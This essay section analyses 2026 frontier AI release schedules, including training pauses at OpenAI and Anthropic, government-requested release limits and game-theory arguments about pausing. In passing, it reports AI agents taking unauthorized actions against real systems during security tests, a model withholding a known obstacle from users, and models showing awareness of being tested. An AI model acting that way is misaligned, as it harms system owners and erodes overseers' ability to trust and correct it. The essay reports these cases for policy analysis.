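- The findings that were still open on launch day, and the dates on which the company resolved them. A growing backlog would point to race pressure, especially if the same problems reappeared in later models.
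- All rollbacks and withdrawals, along with the number of launches. The GPT-4o rollback and the withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra are individual cases, and a fault rate would also have to include problems that companies fixed without an announcement.

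## What happened when companies slowed down or were held back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, withheld models they had built, and limited releases at the US government's request. These interruptions help show whether launches depend on new training or on rivals. If a company stops training and its launches continue, it did not need that training to keep up its pace, at least for a while. If its rivals change their schedules when it stops, competition affects when they release.

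### What an interruption should do

A pause in training takes time to affect launches, because models due to launch soon have already finished training and need only testing, safeguards and setup. If those steps take 30 days, a two-week pause in training that starts on August 1 delays launches due in September but not those due in August. If a company keeps finished models in reserve, outsiders may take even longer to notice a gap.

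While OpenAI can't launch, competition could lead Anthropic either to slow down, because it loses less by waiting, or to hurry, because a launch that OpenAI can't answer may win customers. Hurrying makes more sense if new customers tend to stay. Since both reactions count as evidence of competition, only an unchanged schedule counts against it. A single reaction would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because Anthropic's release intervals in 2026 ranged from 6 to 58 days.

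| Explanation | The company that pauses | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Keeps the pause short and releases whatever is ready | Relax or hurry |
| Iterative deployment | Waits until it has corrected the fault | No change |
| Post-training and cheaper updates | Launches slip after a lag, but point releases continue if only pretraining stops | No change |
| Naming inflation | Fills the gap with small updates under new names | No change |

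### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Over the summer, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes what the company stopped in response to its own incident and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

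| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Until OpenAI had checked each kind of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Many research tasks involving Astra | Still on hold on August 18, until they met stricter security rules |

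Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI had also decided by August 7 to slow Astra's release. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plans.

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the training pause. On September 20 it paused its most capable models for 11 days. In OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that this pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But during those 11 days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29.

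Models that were already finished, or nearly so, probably explain most of this. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Altman said new models were still coming soon and the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). One would expect that lag if launches depend on earlier training. OpenAI also knew enough about Astra by August 7 to judge its hacking ability, so the model was well advanced four weeks before launch. The company didn't name the models in the two-week pause. Astra may have been one of them, in which case its launch could have slipped by a couple of weeks.

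Sol and Luna need a slightly different explanation because they are cheaper models, which a pause on the most capable ones may not have affected. A company with several tiers can stop work on the top tier and still release models in the others.

A simple count of launches does not show the later delays that Altman predicted. OpenAI launched a model every 19 days on average from Astra to GPT-6.2, compared with every 35 days since April overall. But the wait for a better top model was 75 days. The training pause may have contributed to that wait, but OpenAI also withheld a finished candidate in October, so the dates can't show how much each one mattered.

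Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason for the August pause. 刘 describes a suspicion among Chinese internet users that AI companies could use safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell which is the real reason. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists other possible motives, including a wish to cut spending before a stock-market listing and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI was short of computing power soon afterwards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity.

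However, the shortage came to light after Astra's launch, not before the training pause. The pause also came at a bad time commercially. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. 刘 reports that some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed, and news of delays was unlikely to reassure them. The new safeguards also required more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the amount needed to run the monitored models.

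### Anthropic's summer pause and Mythos Preview

Anthropic first said it did not need to pause because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

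Anthropic launched nothing for 39 days between Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. This gap was well above its average of 25 days, but two earlier gaps in 2026 were longer, at 42 and 58 days. The pause may have delayed a launch, but a gap of this length could also be ordinary.

August is also a poor test of how rivals react, because the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, slowed down at once and for similar reasons. Siegler compared the month to a caution flag in a motor race, when every driver slows and nobody may overtake. DeepSeek, however, updated both of its V4 models between late July and mid-August. Anthropic and OpenAI then launched within two days of each other in early September. Each may have relaxed while the other was slow and hurried when the other was ready, or they may equally have finished similar security work at about the same time.

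In an earlier and more informative case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) records that about 40 organizations had access at first and about 150 by June 2. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9.

In the 63 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and those launches, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both were small improvements, but they meant Anthropic kept releasing models while its strongest one was unavailable to most customers. The post-training explanation predicts this pattern.

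A supporter of the competition view could argue that Anthropic released Opus 4.8, a small update, because it had nothing better to offer against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 came out five weeks after GPT-5.5, long enough for competition to have influenced it. The same explanation is doubtful for Opus 4.7, another small update, which came out a week before GPT-5.5 and nine days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic must have been preparing it for longer than nine days.

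### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety and alignment problems, according to 钛媒体, and spent about a month reworking the model. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and about three days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

People who think competition drives releases can point to GPT-6.2 Astra's release date and remaining faults. 钛媒体 reports from OpenAI's system card that in one test the model failed to tell users about a known obstacle in 22% of cases, up from 11% for its predecessor. OpenAI could have kept working on this, but 钛媒体 suspects it couldn't afford to, because it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of just over $10 billion. OpenAI also priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra, which 钛媒体 reads partly as a signal to investors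 that its finances were improving.

The month's delay supports the opposite view. OpenAI held its model back past the planned launch date while Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A company that could never risk being late would have launched in October and fixed the problems afterwards. OpenAI also had Apollo Research and METR examine the model, which was its first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

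The launch's closeness to Anthropic's listing is weaker evidence than it seems. If the rework was equally likely to end on any day in a four-week period, the launch had about an 11% chance of falling in the three days before the listing. A launch on the same day as Fable 5.2 would have looked just as suspicious, so some coincidence of this kind was fairly likely. 钛媒体 may also have mixed up some details. It says GPT-6.2 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, the same figure Apollo reported for GPT-6 Astra in September.

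Safety work explains the delay better than competition does, since a rival's launches gave OpenAI a reason to release sooner. Competition may still have influenced when OpenAI decided the model was good enough. During the delay, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, so its release count shows no gap in October.

### Limits that the government requested

A government request can come closer to a clean experiment, because it may delay one company for reasons unrelated to its training or its rivals. The Trump administration's request for a staged release kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for about two weeks from June 26. The government also requested limits on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

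Rivals kept releasing models and showed little sign of changing their plans. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on June 30, four days into the GPT-5.6 preview. The intervals before and after that launch were 21 and 24 days, both close to Anthropic's average. OpenAI did not obviously rush after Anthropic's June 9 launches either. Its GPT-5.6 preview came 64 days after GPT-5.5, a long interval for OpenAI in 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI also released models in July, around the time GPT-5.6 reached the public.

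This is some evidence against the idea that companies constantly adjust to one another, but it is not conclusive. Two weeks is not long enough to train a new model in response. Rivals also knew that GPT-5.6 already had some users and would probably reach everyone else soon. The government asked both leading companies for limits within a few weeks of each other, so neither had a long period without its main competitor.

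A permanent review process could delay every launch without making launches less frequent. Siegler wrote in August that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. If each review took 30 days, every launch would come 30 days later, but a company could prepare its next model during the review. The interval between launches would grow only if the government reviewed one model at a time, or if the paperwork made each launch much more expensive.

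### Slower releases at Google, Meta and xAI

Observers attributed delays at Google, Meta and xAI to performance or infrastructure rather than safety. Google, for example, scrapped candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Siegler said in August that Google had fallen behind again, and suggested internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI as possible reasons.

Competition doesn't fully explain these delays. A company that has fallen behind should be under strong pressure to release a new flagship, since it has the most to gain, but it can't release a model that doesn't work well. Google could probably have launched a slightly better Pro model but chose not to, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can risk waiting. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google kept releasing cheaper models, through updates to its Flash line, while its most capable tier was late.

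The pressure to release models quickly also depends on how a company earns its money. According to Siegler, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit when those companies' models succeed and have less to lose from releasing their own late.

### The argument against pausing alone

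Anthropic argued in a June 4 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. According to Fudan University's summary, a company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Anthropic wanted leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had stopped.

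More than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that made a similar argument and cited "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each gain a safety benefit *b* from every pause, whoever makes it. A company that pauses alone also loses an amount *ℓ* to its rival, which gains the same amount. One company's payoffs are then:

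| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 2*b* | *b* − *ℓ* |
| **Company continues** | *b* + *ℓ* | 0 |

If *ℓ* is greater than *b*, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get nothing, although each would have gained 2*b* if both had paused.

Companies sometimes paused alone in 2026, which is compatible with the argument because short pauses do a company little harm even when competition is intense. In the release formula, adding two weeks to OpenAI's 35-day interval raises its average daily loss over that interval by only about 6%, while adding six weeks raises it by 33%. The pauses were also partial, and they protected the companies from further accidents of their own, whatever their rivals did.

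A company may also benefit from being seen to pause. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread through recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in these practices. In the payoff table, such benefits would reduce *ℓ* and make pausing alone more attractive.

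In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by trying to stay in front, and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate. Others think voluntary pauses are too unreliable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, rather than improvised decisions. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough.

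Companies' claims that they can't stop alone are also reason to be suspicious, because they give the companies an excuse to continue. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February. In June, five days after calling for a coordinated slowdown, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University notes that the call came three days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing, and quotes analysts who wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

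Even if the argument is right, it concerns the race to build more capable models, which doesn't fully explain release schedules. A company could stay in that race by training at full speed and launching only twice a year. Customers and investors might punish it for launching so rarely, but that is a separate commercial pressure, and the competition explanation depends on showing that it exists.

### Anthropic's delay until January

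On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several measures, including the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to work on safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that makes AI more capable, though Amodei recommends that a law require at least 60 days. Smaller-scale research continues and should recover some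 of the lost time. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about how much the pause would set Anthropic back. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use its chips for post-training in the meantime, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The suspicion is plausible, since Anthropic already had two internal models stronger than Fable 5.2 in November. A third commenter thought OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about as much, so Anthropic could pause without falling behind. If that influenced the decision, Anthropic would be an example of a company slowing down because its rival had.

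The delay tests the post-training explanation. If that explanation is right, point releases should continue because they don't need the postponed base model. At its 2026 average of one launch every 25 days, Anthropic would launch two or three models in December and January. If launches came at random at that rate, the chance of none in those two months would be about 8%.

Anthropic's releases from February to April will be more revealing than any launches in December and January, when the postponed model could not have been ready anyway. Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July and, according to 钛媒体, released the first version at the end of September. If Anthropic also needs about three months, a run that started in November would have led to a release around February, and a run that starts in January will lead to one around April. If Anthropic keeps releasing improved models at its usual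 pace between those months, it can manage without a new base model for at least that long. A clear gap would suggest that its schedule has come to depend on regular pretraining.

The test could mislead if Anthropic releases one of its stronger internal models, because that would keep up the pace of releases without showing that the company can still improve an old base model. Pretraining losses would help distinguish the two cases, if Anthropic continues to publish them, because a better model with the same loss as Fable 5.2 would suggest that the improvement came from post-training.

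Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Rojas. A gap in Fable launches could therefore be due to unfinished safeguards rather than training. Updates to Opus, Sonnet and Haiku would be easier to interpret, provided the pause does not cover them.

OpenAI's schedule offers a separate test of whether competition affects how often companies release models, because OpenAI knows that Anthropic's next base model will be at least six weeks late. A lasting speedup or slowdown in OpenAI's releases between February and April would suggest that it is responding to Anthropic, unless it has another safety problem of its own.
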